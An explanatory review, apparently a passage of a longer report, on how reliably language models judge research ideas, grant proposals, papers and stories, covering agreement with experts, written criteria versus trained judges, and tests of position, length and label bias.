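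If the pairs were equally hard, 58% agreement between two experts would mean that each expert picks the report experts generally prefer 70% of the time (0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58). A judge that always picked that report would agree with a single expert 70% of the time, so the judge's 68% looks almost perfect. But the 95% confidence interval runs from 54% to 80%, and at 54% the judge would pick the generally preferred report only 60% of the time.

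The test also used finished reports, and the judge may be less reliable on bare ideas. When ten qualified raters scored the ideas themselves, Claude's averaged 4.03, random combinations of concepts 3.75 and Gemini's 3.68. In a tournament that GPT-5.5 judged, Gemini's ideas won 54% of their matches, Claude's 49% and the random combinations 41%. These results don't directly contradict each other, because the two exercises used different samples and the tournament was specifically for plausible but unfamiliar ideas. But they do mean that agreement about reports can't validate the tournament's results.

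### Why the results differ

| | Bao and colleagues | Liu and colleagues | Artiles and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Material | Hypotheses in four fields | Ideas for AI research | Reports of AI research |
| Sample | 25,139 sets of ratings | 72 ideas | 10 pairs |
| People judging each item | Usually 1 | 3 | 5 |
| What they knew of the source | That AI wrote it | Not which system | Not which method |
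| Agreement between people | Not measured | 0.57 | 58% |
| Best prompted judge | At most 0.35 | 0.59 | 68% |

Newer and stronger judges probably account for part of the gap. On the same 72 ideas, the correlation with experts rose from 0.43 for Qwen3.8-27B, the weakest judge that Liu and colleagues tried, to 0.59 for Astra. The survey's judges all date from 2025, so its results are weak evidence about the best models of late 2026. Running those models on the survey's hypotheses would be a simple way to measure the change.

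The survey was not blinded, so the scientists knew that AI had written every hypothesis. This would affect the correlations only if they penalized some hypotheses more than others, since taking a point off every rating would leave the correlations unchanged. Senior scientists were less willing to pursue the AI's ideas, but they didn't rate them lower for novelty, feasibility or probability, which suggests that knowing the source had a limited effect on those ratings. It could still affect comparisons between human and AI ideas, but the survey can't make that comparison because it collected no ratings of the scientists' own hypotheses.

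**Range of quality.** Judges agree more when quality varies widely, as they did on the *New Yorker* and machine-written stories. If the experts who correlate at 0.57 judged ideas whose quality varied half as much, and their personal disagreements stayed the same size, their correlation would fall to 0.25, which is typical of grant reviewers. If Astra's correlation of 0.59 is with single experts, and its errors also stayed the same size, it would fall to about 0.26. The same judge and experts could therefore produce encouraging results on one set of ideas and discouraging results on another.

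The 72 ideas came from six systems whose proposals differed in format as well as content, which may have widened the range. Liu and colleagues found that the judges' average soundness score for their own system rose from 3.79 to 4.08 when the system described the same ideas in more detail. If the experts also rewarded detail, some of their agreement with Astra could be about presentation.

With 72 ideas, a single correlation of 0.59 has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.41 to 0.72. Averaging over six qualities narrows the interval somewhat, but the difference between 0.57 and 0.59 is far too small to show that Astra is better than an expert. The survey's correlations are much more precise, but they still lack a ceiling.

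The studies also differ in subject. Both favourable studies cover AI research, while the survey left out arXiv, where most computing preprints appear. Language models may judge AI research unusually well because so much of it, including many of its peer reviews, is online. Together, the studies somewhat support the view that the strongest recent models judge AI research about as well as one expert does. They don't show that the same models could judge biology or sociology equally well.

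### Grant proposals

Funders usually keep proposals and reviewers' scores confidential, so there have been few tests on real grants. The largest is *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models* (Thelwall, Pride and colleagues, 2026), which used six open-weight models to score 2,267 proposals from four British funding calls held in 2023, two in social science and two in engineering and physical science. The best model was Google's Gemma 3 27B, with scores averaged over ten differently worded prompts.

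| Average rank correlation | With one reviewer | With one member of the funding panel |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| Another reviewer, or another panel member | 0.24 | 0.38 |

Gemma's correlation with the reviewers' average score was 0.26. This should be compared with how well one more reviewer would have matched the average, which is about 0.34 if three reviewers had rated each proposal, rather than with the 0.24 correlation between individual reviewers. Gemma did worse than a single reviewer in all four calls. The highest correlation any judge could have with one reviewer is √0.24, or about 0.49. Correcting for that limit, Gemma's correlation with the reviewers' shared view is about 0.38. Gemma's scores therefore account for 14% of the variance in that shared view, compared with 24% for a single reviewer's.

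The comparison with panel members is less straightforward because they had read the reviewers' scores and comments before giving their own, so their agreement was not independent. They also scored only the proposals that survived the first stage, which reduces the range of quality.

The models were at a disadvantage because they received only the sections on vision and approach and had to run offline on the funder's secure system, which ruled out the strongest commercial models. Their scores also fell in a narrow range, as in the survey. Gemma's scores had a standard deviation of about 0.3 points on a scale from 1 to 6, compared with about 0.8 for the reviewers' scores.

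Sandström and Thelwall used 142 publicly available applications for Swedish medical fellowships from 1994. Gemma 3 27B again did best, and its scores correlated with the average expert score at 0.33 when it read only titles and summaries. This was 56% of the correlation between reviewers, which implies that the reviewers' scores correlated with each other at about 0.59. According to Thelwall and colleagues, Gemma's correlation fell to 0.24 when it read the full text. With 142 proposals, that drop could easily be chance, but it gives no sign that the model made good use of the methods and detail in the full proposal. The model may have relied on cues such as the topic. The experts also scored the applicants' competence, but the researchers had removed personal information from what the models read.

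In 1997 Christine Wennerås and Agnes Wold found that women who submitted these Swedish applications had to be substantially more productive than men to receive comparable scores from the same reviewers. A machine judge could therefore match those scores more closely just by reproducing the bias.

For the foundation with 200 proposals, results like Gemma's would justify only a small role for the model, because given two proposals, it would pick the one with the higher average reviewer score about 57% to 61% of the time. The Spanish foundation "la Caixa" already uses language models for an initial screening, but it sends low-scoring proposals to two human experts and rejects them without full review only if both experts also consider them weak. Thelwall and colleagues suggest that models could help in this way. Their study measured only rank correlation over whole calls, so it doesn't show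 how many good proposals a particular cut-off would reject. Applicants might also start writing for the model once they knew it was scoring proposals, and scores from past calls can't show how that would affect the screening.

### Conference papers

Some machine-learning conferences publish the reviews of rejected papers, which makes stronger models easier to test. *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez, 2026) used 300 submissions to the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations. The conference had selected 100 for talks and 100 for posters, and had rejected the rest. The researchers matched the three groups by topic and removed any sign of the decision. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.6 then reviewed each paper once, without access to the web.

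All three models rated accepted papers higher than rejected ones on the whole, but none separated talks from posters. The human ratings did separate them, with medians of 6.5 for talks and 5.33 for posters.

The published test statistics fit a comparison of 100 accepted papers with 50 rejected ones, not the 200 and 100 that the researchers describe. If the smaller numbers are right, GPT-5.4 would rate a random accepted paper above a random rejected one about 79% of the time, Claude 75% and Gemini 69%, counting ties as half. The average human rating would be higher for the accepted paper 92% of the time.

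The human ratings had a large advantage in this comparison. Each was an average over several reviewers, and the conference had used those ratings in its decisions. Each model gave one rating, most often a 4, 6 or 8, and a scale that coarse can hide a difference of about one point between talks and posters. A fairer test would compare one model review with one human review that the conference had not used. Averaging several reviews from each model would also help.

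Still, the result is a reason to be cautious about using a model to choose the very best work. The foundation has to find 20 proposals out of 200, and a judge that can tell good from poor may be unable to tell excellent from good. The models also complained more often that a paper lacked comparisons with existing methods, while human reviewers more often raised concerns about the amount of computation required.

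### Confidential and rejected proposals

Thelwall and colleagues describe their study as the first analysis of language-model scores for contemporary general research grants. No one yet knows how well the strongest current models would do with complete proposals. A funder could find out by running the models within its own secure system and comparing each with a held-out reviewer. The proposals would have to cover the full range of quality, including those rejected at the first stage.

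In the British calls, proposals with low average reviewer scores never reached the panel, so they have no panel scores. If the reviewers scored a proposal low and the model scored it high, there is usually no later judgment to show which was wrong. The funder could send a sample of these proposals, mixed with some that both had rated highly, to a second group of reviewers who did not know the earlier scores. If the second group often agreed with the model, the model would have found merit that the first reviewers missed.

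## Written criteria compared with training on past choices

A foundation can tell a model what it values, or it can train the model on proposals it has already funded or rejected. The model that Bao and colleagues trained on scientists' ratings was only slightly better than the best prompted judge. But their prompted judges all used one rubric, and a better rubric might have improved their performance. To find out how much of people's taste a rubric can capture, an evaluator has to compare a model given the best available criteria to one trained on those people's choices.

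### Three models of the same choices

Spangher and colleagues made this comparison with CreativePreferences, a collection of 2.8 million texts from software, mathematics, law, academia, journalism, fiction and humor. They recorded what people had already done with the texts, such as merging a piece of code, accepting a paper or voting for a joke, rather than asking anyone to rate them. Of the 317 million preferences in the collection, only 16 million are individual decisions, reviews and votes, and the rest are totals of votes and other reactions.

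For each of 42 tasks, such as predicting which papers win a prize, the researchers compared three models:

- The **program model** uses only small programs, which check things like whether a code change passes its tests or how a story's paragraphs vary in length.
- The **criteria model** adds written criteria. A language model reads the text and scores it on each one, for example on whether the rhythm holds when someone reads the story aloud.
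- The **full model** reads the text itself, usually along with the criterion scores, and learns directly from the past choices.

The articulability gap is the difference in performance between the criteria model and the full model. It means little if the criteria are poor, so the researchers searched widely for good ones. They drew on 53,413 criteria from online rubrics, professional guides and community rules, and ran four algorithms that propose new ones. One algorithm shows a language model some texts and their outcomes, asks what might explain the different outcomes, then repeats the question with texts whose outcomes the current criteria predict incorrectly.

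### The Reddit stories

The comparison uses a measure called AUC. For stories, AUC is the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen popular story above a randomly chosen unpopular one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On stories from Reddit's WritingPrompts forum, the criteria model reached 0.665 and the full model 0.792. Subtracting the 0.5 that guessing would give leaves 0.165 for the criteria model and 0.292 for the full model:

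(0.665 − 0.5) / (0.792 − 0.5) = 0.165 / 0.292 = 57%

The criteria therefore capture 57% of the recoverable signal, and the articulability gap is the other 43%. "Recoverable" here means what one fairly small model (8 billion parameters) could learn from the text. A stronger full model might learn more, which would make the gap larger.

When the two models chose different stories from several written for the same prompt, the full model chose the readers' favorite about 1.5 times as often as the criteria model did. For citations of academic papers, the ratio was 4.4 to 1.

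Both models also ranked stories written by language models. For a prompt about a necromancer, the criteria model ranked highest a scene between a master and an apprentice, half of it dialogue. The full model preferred a first-person account with no dialogue. Across 7,236 generated stories, the criteria model favored escalation, payoff and dialogue, while the full model favored rhythm, subtext, ambiguity and voice. No readers rated these stories, so the experiment shows that the models rank stories differently, but not which model ranks them better. It also shows that naming a quality in the criteria isn't enough to make the two models weigh it equally, since the full model gave rhythm more weight even though it was already among the written criteria.

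### Removing spurious cues

Some of the full model's lead may come from cues that have little to do with quality. If horror prompts attract both more votes and more first-person stories, for example, the model may learn to rate first-person stories higher. To find such cues, Spangher and colleagues checked whether a cue carried information from outside the text, such as the time of posting, and whether it still predicted votes among otherwise similar texts, such as stories in one genre. They also asked a language model whether the cue reflected the quality of the work or only its circumstances. They tested this procedure by planting false cues, such as a footnote mark on 55% of the popular jokes and 15% of the others, and it found all of them.

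They then deleted cues like signatures and web links from the texts. When a cue appeared in more than 60% of the data, they compared texts only within groups that shared it. For the other cues, they used regression to subtract the cue's effect from each model's score. On the Reddit stories, accounting for 70 spurious cues lowered the full model's AUC by about 0.05, and they estimate that accounting for all such cues would lower it to about 0.73.

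### Estimating the criteria nobody found

The search could also have missed useful criteria, which would make the gap look too large. To estimate how much they had missed, the researchers used capture–recapture, a method that ecologists use to estimate how many species remain unseen. If nearly everything in the latest catch is familiar, there is probably little left to find. Their estimate of the value of the missing criteria is

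*G* × *μ* / (1 − *μ*)

where *G* is the improvement from the last round of searching and *μ* is the share of that round's proposals that were new. Suppose the last round raised AUC by 0.004 and 20% of its proposals were new. Then all further rounds together should add about 0.004 × 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.001.

The formula assumes that searches find the more valuable criteria first. The researchers tested it by cutting seven searches short at 30 points, and the improvement that followed never exceeded the estimate. The result supports the assumption, but it can't rule out a rare and valuable criterion that none of the searches would propose. On the Reddit stories, going from 8 criteria to 144 raised AUC from 0.607 to 0.665, and the estimated limit was 0.668.

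If these estimates hold for the Reddit stories, the full model would fall to 0.73 and the criteria model would rise to 0.668. The criteria would then capture 0.168 of the 0.230 above 0.5, or 73% of the signal instead of 57%. The true share may be lower than 73%, because removing the same cues could weaken the criteria model too. Still, the size of the gap depends a good deal on which cues count as legitimate, and people can reasonably disagree about that.

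### What could still inflate the gap

Part of the gap may come from what the judge has read rather than from the limits of written criteria. Two people examined 50 texts per task that the full model rated much higher than the criteria model did. In 22% of these texts, they noticed something that depended on comparison with other texts, usually novelty. The full model had trained on thousands of stories from the same forum, whereas the criteria judge scored each text separately. A criterion such as "unlike the other stories on this forum" is easy to write, but a judge can't apply it without knowing those stories.

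No expert wrote a rubric for the study, and an experienced fiction editor might state criteria that neither the algorithms nor the online guides contain. The researchers also trained the full model with and without the criterion scores and reported whichever version did better, which gives the full model a small advantage.

Other explanations for the gap seem less likely. Spangher and colleagues estimate that an ideal judge would change the criteria model's performance by at most 0.031 on any task, and more flexible ways of combining the criteria made no difference. They also tried separate criteria for different kinds of story, in case fans of each kind wanted different things, but the gap hardly changed. There is therefore probably a gap for the Reddit stories, though it may be well below 43%.

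### How the gap varies

The criteria's share of the signal depends on what people were choosing and how they chose:

| Choice | Share captured by criteria |
|---|---|
| Stories on best-of lists | about 100% |
| Upvotes for jokes on Reddit | about 85% |
| Prizes for academic papers | 64% |
| Acceptance of academic papers | 61% |
| Citations of academic papers | 58% |
| Upvotes for stories on Reddit | 57% |

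Criteria such as misdirection worked well for humor, which the researchers had expected to be among the hardest fields to put into words. Choices by editors and juries were generally easier to capture than the votes of a crowd, and the gap tended to grow with the number of people involved (rank correlation 0.46 over 28 tasks). This fits Collins's idea of collective tacit knowledge, which belongs to a society rather than to its members. A simpler explanation is that a crowd can contain several groups that want different things, so a single set of criteria may fit none of them well. Spangher and colleagues tested this for groups they could identify, such as readers of different genres, but crowds can divide in other ways.

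Paper acceptance is the closest of these tasks to the foundation's problem. When each model chose one paper from a group, the full model picked an accepted paper 11 percentage points more often. A foundation with a long record of decisions would therefore have some reason to train a model on it, if it is willing to repeat its past preferences.

### Conveying a concept from one model to another

A rubric can also fail because the judge understands a criterion differently from its writer. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (Spangher, Ho and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models can convey criteria to one another, using 1,270 concepts such as "the joke ends with a surprise". One model labels texts according to a concept. Another reads the labeled texts and infers the instruction behind the labels. The first model then labels other texts using the inferred instruction, and the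 researchers measure how well these labels match the ones it gives using the original concept.

They ran this test with 14 models of different sizes and examined how the match improved as the models became more capable. Their standard was a set of simple rules that a program can check, such as whether a text contains a question mark.

| Result | Concepts | Typical examples |
|---|---|---|
| Leveled off near the standard, or above it | 321 | the setup and punchline of a joke |
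| Still improving with the strongest models | 884 | whether a story's world is coherent |
| Leveled off clearly below the standard | 65 | comic voice, a community's in-jokes |

The 65 concepts that leveled off early often depend on who wrote a text and which group it is for. Tripling the number of labeled texts did not help, nor did using GPT-5.6, a much stronger model than the other 14. Adding worked examples to the instructions for 449 concepts improved the match by less than the normal variation between runs. People often agree about the 65 difficult concepts. In human studies covering 37 of them, people agreed moderately or strongly on 76% of those 37 concepts.

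That agreement shows that people can recognize these concepts, but not that they can explain them to each other. The test can also miss errors. If the first model treats "vivid" as meaning "long", the other model can easily infer the rule, and the concept will appear to have passed between them perfectly. The 884 concepts that are still improving may level off too.

The two studies agree only partly. Better judges may leave most of the articulability gap in place, even though most of the concepts seem to become easier to convey as models improve. If an ideal judge would improve the criteria model by no more than 0.031, most of the gap must have other causes, such as qualities that no criterion names or comparisons that the judge cannot make.

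### What a judge's activations contain

A judge can also pick up information about a text that its score leaves out. In *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*, Haldar, Cho and colleagues (2026) looked for such information in the activations, the values a network computes internally as it processes a text. They had two open models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5, score 1,600 news summaries for coherence, consistency with the source, fluency and relevance. They recorded the activations just before each score and separated them into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at any one time. For each criterion, they selected a few dozen features that distinguished good summaries from bad ones.

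They then trained a probe, a simple statistical model that predicts the experts' rating from those features, and tested it on 320 other summaries. The table gives agreement with the experts as Krippendorff's alpha:

| Quality | Gemma 3, reported score | Gemma 3, probe | Qwen 3.5, reported score | Qwen 3.5, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.68 |
| Consistency | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.69 |
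| Fluency | −0.42 | 0.56 | −0.11 | 0.60 |
| Relevance | 0.48 | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.59 |

The probe did better in seven of the eight cases, although both differences for relevance are small enough to be due to chance. The rubric may partly explain the most striking result, which was for fluency. Under it, the judges had to look for formatting problems, and all the summaries were in lower case, so the judges may have penalized something that the experts ignored.

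The probes also had an advantage over the judges because only the probes learned from the experts' ratings. Haldar and colleagues checked this by fitting the judges' reported scores to the same ratings. Agreement improved but stayed below the probes' level. The probes may also have recognized which of the 16 summarizing systems wrote a summary, since summaries from every system appeared in both the training and test sets.

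Even so, the result is a reason to be careful about the articulability gap. The criteria model works only with the scores that its judge reports. If story judges also lose information when they report scores, that loss explains part of the gap, and better wording would not recover it. The experiment covered only news summaries and two open models, so nobody yet knows whether the same is true of fiction or research.

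### Training on journal tiers

Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, trained judges on where papers had appeared. Experts sorted the journals of eight social sciences into four tiers, from "exceptional" to "limited". A language model condensed each article into a research pitch of 120 to 150 words that left out the results, the authors and the journal. The trained judges then had to identify the tier of new pitches. In management, the researchers also tested human experts and the leading general-purpose models of early 2026:

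| Judge of 120 management pitches | Correct tier |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 25% |
| Average of 11 leading models with a written rubric | 31.1% |
| Individual expert, on average | 36.2% |
| Best of the 11 leading models | 38.8% |
| Majority vote of junior researchers | 40.8% |
| Majority vote of experts | 41.6% |
| Best trained model | 59.2% |

The best of the trained models had only 4 billion parameters and learned from 4,479 earlier pitches. In the other fields, the top scores among trained models ranged from 55.0% in public administration to 85.5% in psychology.

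The gap between the trained model and the experts is hard to interpret. Only about three experts rated each pitch, and their majority vote covers only the 89 pitches without a tie. But a bigger panel would probably not have closed the gap, since the junior researchers gave about 21 ratings per pitch and did no better. Averaging reduces individual noise, so the juniors seem to have had a different standard or needed information that the pitches left out. The survey also asked people to rate the quality of the idea, while the model was trained specifically to predict the journal's tier.

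The comparison with the leading models depends heavily on the format. When assigning pitches to tiers, those models used the scale badly. Claude Opus 4.6 put 87% of the pitches in one tier, and six of the 11 models never used the lowest. When the researchers instead showed pairs of pitches and asked for the better one, Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the pitch from the higher tier 77% of the time and GPT-5.2 79% of the time. A trained version of GPT-4.1 reached 84%, up from 76% before training. The general-purpose models could therefore rank pitches reasonably well, and much of what training added was knowledge of the boundaries between tiers.

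### Journal fashion or merit

Critics can object that the trained models learned what different journals tend to publish rather than what makes an idea good. Journals specialize, and a short pitch reveals its topic. For example, the lowest tier in management includes the *Journal of Personnel Psychology*, so a model might learn to mark down any pitch about hiring.

Gong and colleagues reply that untrained models score close to chance, although their pretraining data probably included a great deal about journal rankings. They argue that these models would do better if surface cues were enough. This reply is weak, because a model may need training to learn which topics go with which tier, which is what the objection says happened. The untrained models also scored well above chance when they compared pairs.

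The researchers also shortened the pitches to between 40 and 60 words, which removed much of the theoretical and persuasive language. The trained GPT-4.1 correctly identified the tiers of 49% of the shortened pitches, down from 55% at full length, but a smaller trained model's accuracy fell from 58% to 33%. Another model, trained only on articles from 2015 to 2020, scored 47% on pitches from 2025 or later, while the same model trained on recent data scored 58%. These results make it unlikely that GPT-4.1 relied mainly on polished wording, or that the model trained on older articles learned only short-lived trends. The models could still be relying on topic, which survives shortening, or on specialties that journals keep for decades.

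If the models had learned something general about good ideas, some of it should carry over to other fields. GPT-4.1, trained on management alone, averaged 38% in the seven other social sciences. The smaller models averaged 32% to 33%, about the same as untrained leading models. Most of what the models learned therefore applies to one field, although merit may also differ from field to field.

A more direct test would leave several journals out of the training data and check whether the model still places their articles in the right tier. Another would compare articles on the same topic from different tiers. Gong and colleagues accept that a journal's tier is only a proxy for merit, and that their models may inherit a bias toward safe, incremental work. They recommend using the models for triage, because accuracy averaged 95% on the tenth of pitches where the models were most confident. But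 a model that had learned journals' specialties would also be most confident about pitches on an obvious specialty, so the objection still applies to these pitches.

### Does reasoning before the verdict help?

Many evaluators ask a judge to write out its reasoning before it gives a verdict. Most of the evidence suggests that this doesn't improve judgments of taste:

| Comparison | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
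|---|---|---|
| Reward models trained on Reddit stories | 78% | 72% |
| Models trained on management journal tiers | 55–59% | 40% |
| GPT-5.5 judging journal tiers in eight fields | 32.3% | 31.2% |

The Reddit result comes from Fein and colleagues, who trained one set of models to give only a verdict and another to reason first, using explanations written by GPT-4.1. Reasoning first lowered accuracy, but by less in bigger models, and the best reasoning model reached 74%. The reasoning models may therefore have done worse because they learned from another model's explanations, or because they were too small to use them well. The prompted judges in that study all had to explain themselves first, so their results can't show whether explaining helped.

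The journal-tier comparison in management is less informative, because the models with and without reasoning were also trained differently. The models without reasoning were trained directly on the correct labels, while the reasoning model was trained by reinforcement learning, with rewards for final answers that were right or nearly right. The GPT-5.5 comparison avoids this problem by using one model with its reasoning switched on and off. The two conditions differed by only about one percentage point, and the model was so close to chance in both that it had little ability for reasoning to improve.

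The main evidence on the other side is that one reasoning reward model scored 81.8% on the English part of WritingPreferenceBench. But the better of the other two reasoning models scored only 62.5% in *Beyond Correctness*, almost the same as a reward model that wrote no reasoning (62.6%). Much of the best model's lead probably comes from something other than reasoning, such as its training data. Among the prompted judges in the same study, reasoning ability barely correlated with accuracy (0.08).

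This evidence gives no good reason to expect that reasoning will make a judge's overall preferences more accurate. However, none of these studies tested the strongest models of late 2026, and none separated questions of taste from questions a judge can answer by reasoning. Reasoning could still help a model decide whether a proposed experiment is large enough, even if it doesn't help the model judge which question is more interesting. The foundation could test this by running the same judge on its own proposals with and without reasoning, then comparing the results separately for feasibility and interest.

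## Tests in which the better version is known in advance

People can disagree about how good a story is and still know how a sound judge would treat certain pairs. The order in which two stories are presented doesn't affect their quality, so the judge should choose the same story when the order is swapped. A mystery missing its last page is worse than the complete version, so it should score lower. An evaluator can make thousands of such comparisons without asking a panel to rate anything.

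In an invariance test, the evaluator changes something irrelevant and checks that the verdict stays the same. In a sensitivity test, the evaluator damages the work and checks that the verdict gets worse. An evaluator needs both tests, because a judge that gives every story a 7 passes every invariance test, and one that marks down any altered text passes every sensitivity test.

A foundation testing a machine judge of grant proposals could swap the order of two proposals, change the layout, replace an applicant's name or reword the question, and expect the same choice each time. It could also make a proposal worse by shuffling its paragraphs, making the sample size in the methods contradict the one in the budget, or replacing its idea with a published one presented as new, and expect the judge to prefer the original. A judge that misses the copied idea can't assess originality, however well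 it agrees with a review panel on other proposals.

### Order and repetition

The largest set of invariance tests comes from a June 2026 study by Norman and colleagues, which covered 21 judges and about 541,000 judgments. The researchers showed each pair of chatbot answers in both orders and counted how often the judge picked the answer in slot A. An unbiased judge would do so half the time, so the researchers defined position bias as the distance from 0.5. This bias ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B, a small model.

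A judge can have position bias and still be highly repeatable. When the researchers reran the judges on the same pairs, test–retest reliability was 0.992 for Qwen and 0.988 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had a position bias of 0.125. A judge that always chose the first answer would score a perfect 1. Running the foundation's model twice would therefore not reveal position bias unless the second run reversed the order of each pair.

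The bias figures need some caution. When a judge sees every pair in both orders, only pairs on which its verdict flips can move slot A's share away from 50%. The bias of 0.057 reported for Llama 3.3 70B would therefore require flips on at least 11.4% of pairs, but its reported flip rate is 7.7%. The two figures may come from different pairs, or the bias measure may count tied verdicts as losses for slot A. The flip rate is easier to interpret. Its median was 9% on MT-Bench, the set of chatbot conversations, and 17% on JudgeBench, which has harder questions with correct answers.

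Repeatability also depends on the settings. Norman and colleagues ran every judge at temperature 0, which makes a model choose its most probable next word. Earlier studies they cite found that judges repeated their verdicts on more than 95% of reruns at that setting, but on as few as 70% at temperature 1. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that two judges changed about 14% of their verdicts when the answers were unchanged. On one reasoning question, GPT-4.1-mini's flip rate was 56%.

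In the same study, kappa was 34 to 41 percentage points below the match rate on MT-Bench. The researchers attribute the gap to chance, but chance can't explain most of it. If one third of matches are expected by chance, a match rate of 85% gives a kappa of 0.775, not the 0.48 they report. The match rate leaves out every pair that people called a tie, while kappa appears to include them. A kappa of 0.48 would mean matching people on only about 65% of all pairs. The judges therefore seem poor at recognizing when people find two answers equally good. This matters a great deal for stories and proposals of similar merit.

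Results on one benchmark also transferred badly to others. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of the 21 judges on MT-Bench and twentieth on JudgeBench.

### Length

Studies from around 2023 reported that length and style explained 20% to 40% of the variation in judges' verdicts. In the 21-judge study, the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was below 0.011 for every judge. Norman and colleagues conclude that length bias is no longer a leading concern with standard pairwise prompts, though they used only one prompt and switched off the models' built-in reasoning.

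The correlations are small enough to raise doubts about the measure. With 2,391 pairs, chance alone would typically move a correlation by about 0.02, and longer chatbot answers are often more complete, so even a fair judge might prefer them somewhat. A more direct test is to pad an answer without changing anything else. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) ran this test and measured a bias towards padding of 0.55 for a model with 1.7 billion parameters and about 0.13 for MiniMax's much stronger models. Changing the order of the answers changed 12% to 15% of the MiniMax models' verdicts and 32% of the small model's.

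Given these studies, the general warning that machine judges simply reward the longer answer no longer applies, at least to strong models comparing chatbot answers. The older flip rates of 25% to 50% are also out of date for such models. Neither result can safely be extended to fiction, where some judges in LongJudgeBench flipped on more than half of the pairs. Length bias also varies by judge: *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found it in three of its four judges but not in Skywork.

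Showing each pair in both orders and averaging the results removes any overall advantage for one position. Padding is harder to correct for, because an evaluator who adjusts for length may also penalize useful detail.

### Names, polish and the wording of the question

A model can recognize the author of a famous text even when the evaluator removes the name. Moëll (2026), in *What is Good?*, asked the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 to rate 30 texts, ranging from work by Nobel Prize winners to anonymous forum posts. The model identified the author or work in its written reasoning in six cases, all in the top two of six quality tiers. Moëll then wrote imitations of five celebrated authors on new subjects. Over five runs, the originals averaged 9.3 out of 10 and the imitations 7.8. As Moëll acknowledges, the imitations were also worse writing, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of fame.

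A cleaner test puts different author labels on the same text. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reports that labeling a text as the judge's own work, or as another model's, is enough to bias the verdict. An evaluator can avoid this bias by removing the labels, but can't keep a model trained on *Mrs Dalloway* from recognizing a passage of the novel.

Whether a change should affect a judge's rating depends on the quality it is rating. In *Aspect-Guided Multi-Level Perturbation Analysis of Large Language Models in Automated Peer Review* (2025), superficial presentation errors rightly had no effect on an AI reviewer's ratings of a paper's soundness and contribution. The same errors could reasonably have lowered a rating for presentation.

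Rewording the question can change what a judge looks for. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, asked small models to choose between a story and the same words in random order. They tested each model before and after post-training, the stage that turns a raw language model into an assistant. The table shows how often the judge preferred the real story, over 60 pairs:

| Judge | Asked which is "better" | Asked which is "more creative" |
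|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2, before post-training | 100% | 95% |
| OLMo-2, final version | 98% | 48% |
| Zephyr, before post-training | 97% | 88% |
| Zephyr, trained on example answers | 88% | 13% |
| Zephyr, final version | 98% | 40% |

A readable story should beat scrambled text whether the judge is asked which is "better" or which is "more creative". OLMo-2's trained versions mostly chose whichever text was in slot A, whereas the middle version of Zephyr confidently chose the scrambled text. Nik Khah and Bahreini suggest that it treated "creative" as "unusual". The result shows why an evaluator should test the exact question that the judge will answer. It isn't evidence that large judges misunderstand creativity, because these models have only 7 billion parameters and their choices between real stories were more varied.

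### Damaged stories

All the judges in that study detected crude damage easily, preferring a complete story to its first sentence at least 95% of the time. But when one of two intact stories was written for a different prompt, they chose the relevant one only 50% to 70% of the time, even when asked which was better. A competition with a set theme would need to test separately whether its judges notice when a story is off the theme.

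Models can also miss deleted sentences. *Help Me Write a Story* (2025) gave models damaged stories and asked for feedback. The models called 21% of the stories with deleted sentences "perfect as-is", compared with 23% of the intact stories. They found something to criticize in 79% of the damaged stories and 77% of the intact ones, so they hardly distinguished the two groups. A detection rate means little without the false-alarm rate, since the 79% alone might suggest that the models were good at finding the damage.

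Some deleted sentences may not have been needed, in which case calling the story perfect was no mistake. The same difficulty affects Moëll's second experiment, which damaged five canonical passages in several ways and measured how far DeepSeek R1's scores fell on a 10-point scale:

| Change to the passage | Average fall in score |
|---|---|
| Simpler vocabulary | 0.4 |
| More generic voice | 2.3 |
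| Simpler structure | 2.8 |
| Combined damage | 5.6 |

Scores fell only slightly when the vocabulary was made plainer, which could mean that the judge undervalues word choice or that plainer words did these passages little harm. The effect of a generic voice ranged from 5.7 points for Woolf to 0.4 for Orwell. Readers who compared the original and altered passages could show which of these differences the judge got right.

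A skilled writer can damage a text more realistically than a program that deletes sentences. In an example from *Calibrated Surprise* (2026), an experienced writer weakened a scene in which a woman agrees to appear onstage as an object lesson. Her "bolt of fright" became slight tiredness, and her moral unease disappeared. The grammar is still correct and the events are much the same, so a judge has to notice what the scene has lost to pick the original.

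### Planted flaws in research

Research papers allow more precise sensitivity tests because an evaluator can insert something that specialists agree is an error. *Large language models for automated scholarly paper review* (2025), a survey, describes a 2023 experiment in which Liu and Shah put one technical error into each of 13 computer science papers. Language models found seven of the 13 errors (54%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 25% to 81%).

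An AI reviewer can find a flaw without lowering its score to match. In the peer-review study that tested presentation errors, researchers also weakened papers' contribution, soundness and presentation, and the AI reviewer often penalized them only mildly. When the researchers replaced details of the method with vague descriptions, the reviewer sometimes criticized the presentation without identifying that the method was no longer sound. The problem was more pronounced in *BadScientist* (2025), where AI reviewers often raised integrity concerns about fabricated papers but still recommended acceptance. Attempts to classify papers as fabricated or genuine did only slightly better than guessing.

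Most of these rates come from models released in 2025 or earlier, and the strongest judges of late 2026 may catch more. But passing a fixed set of tests can create false confidence. *Breaking the Illusion of Review Reliability under Static Evaluation* (2026) found that testing with only one version of each alteration missed weaknesses that other versions exposed, and that the effect depended on the altered paper's original score. The foundation would be safer planting each kind of flaw in many proposals, both strong and weak, and writing it differently each time.

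### Self-preference

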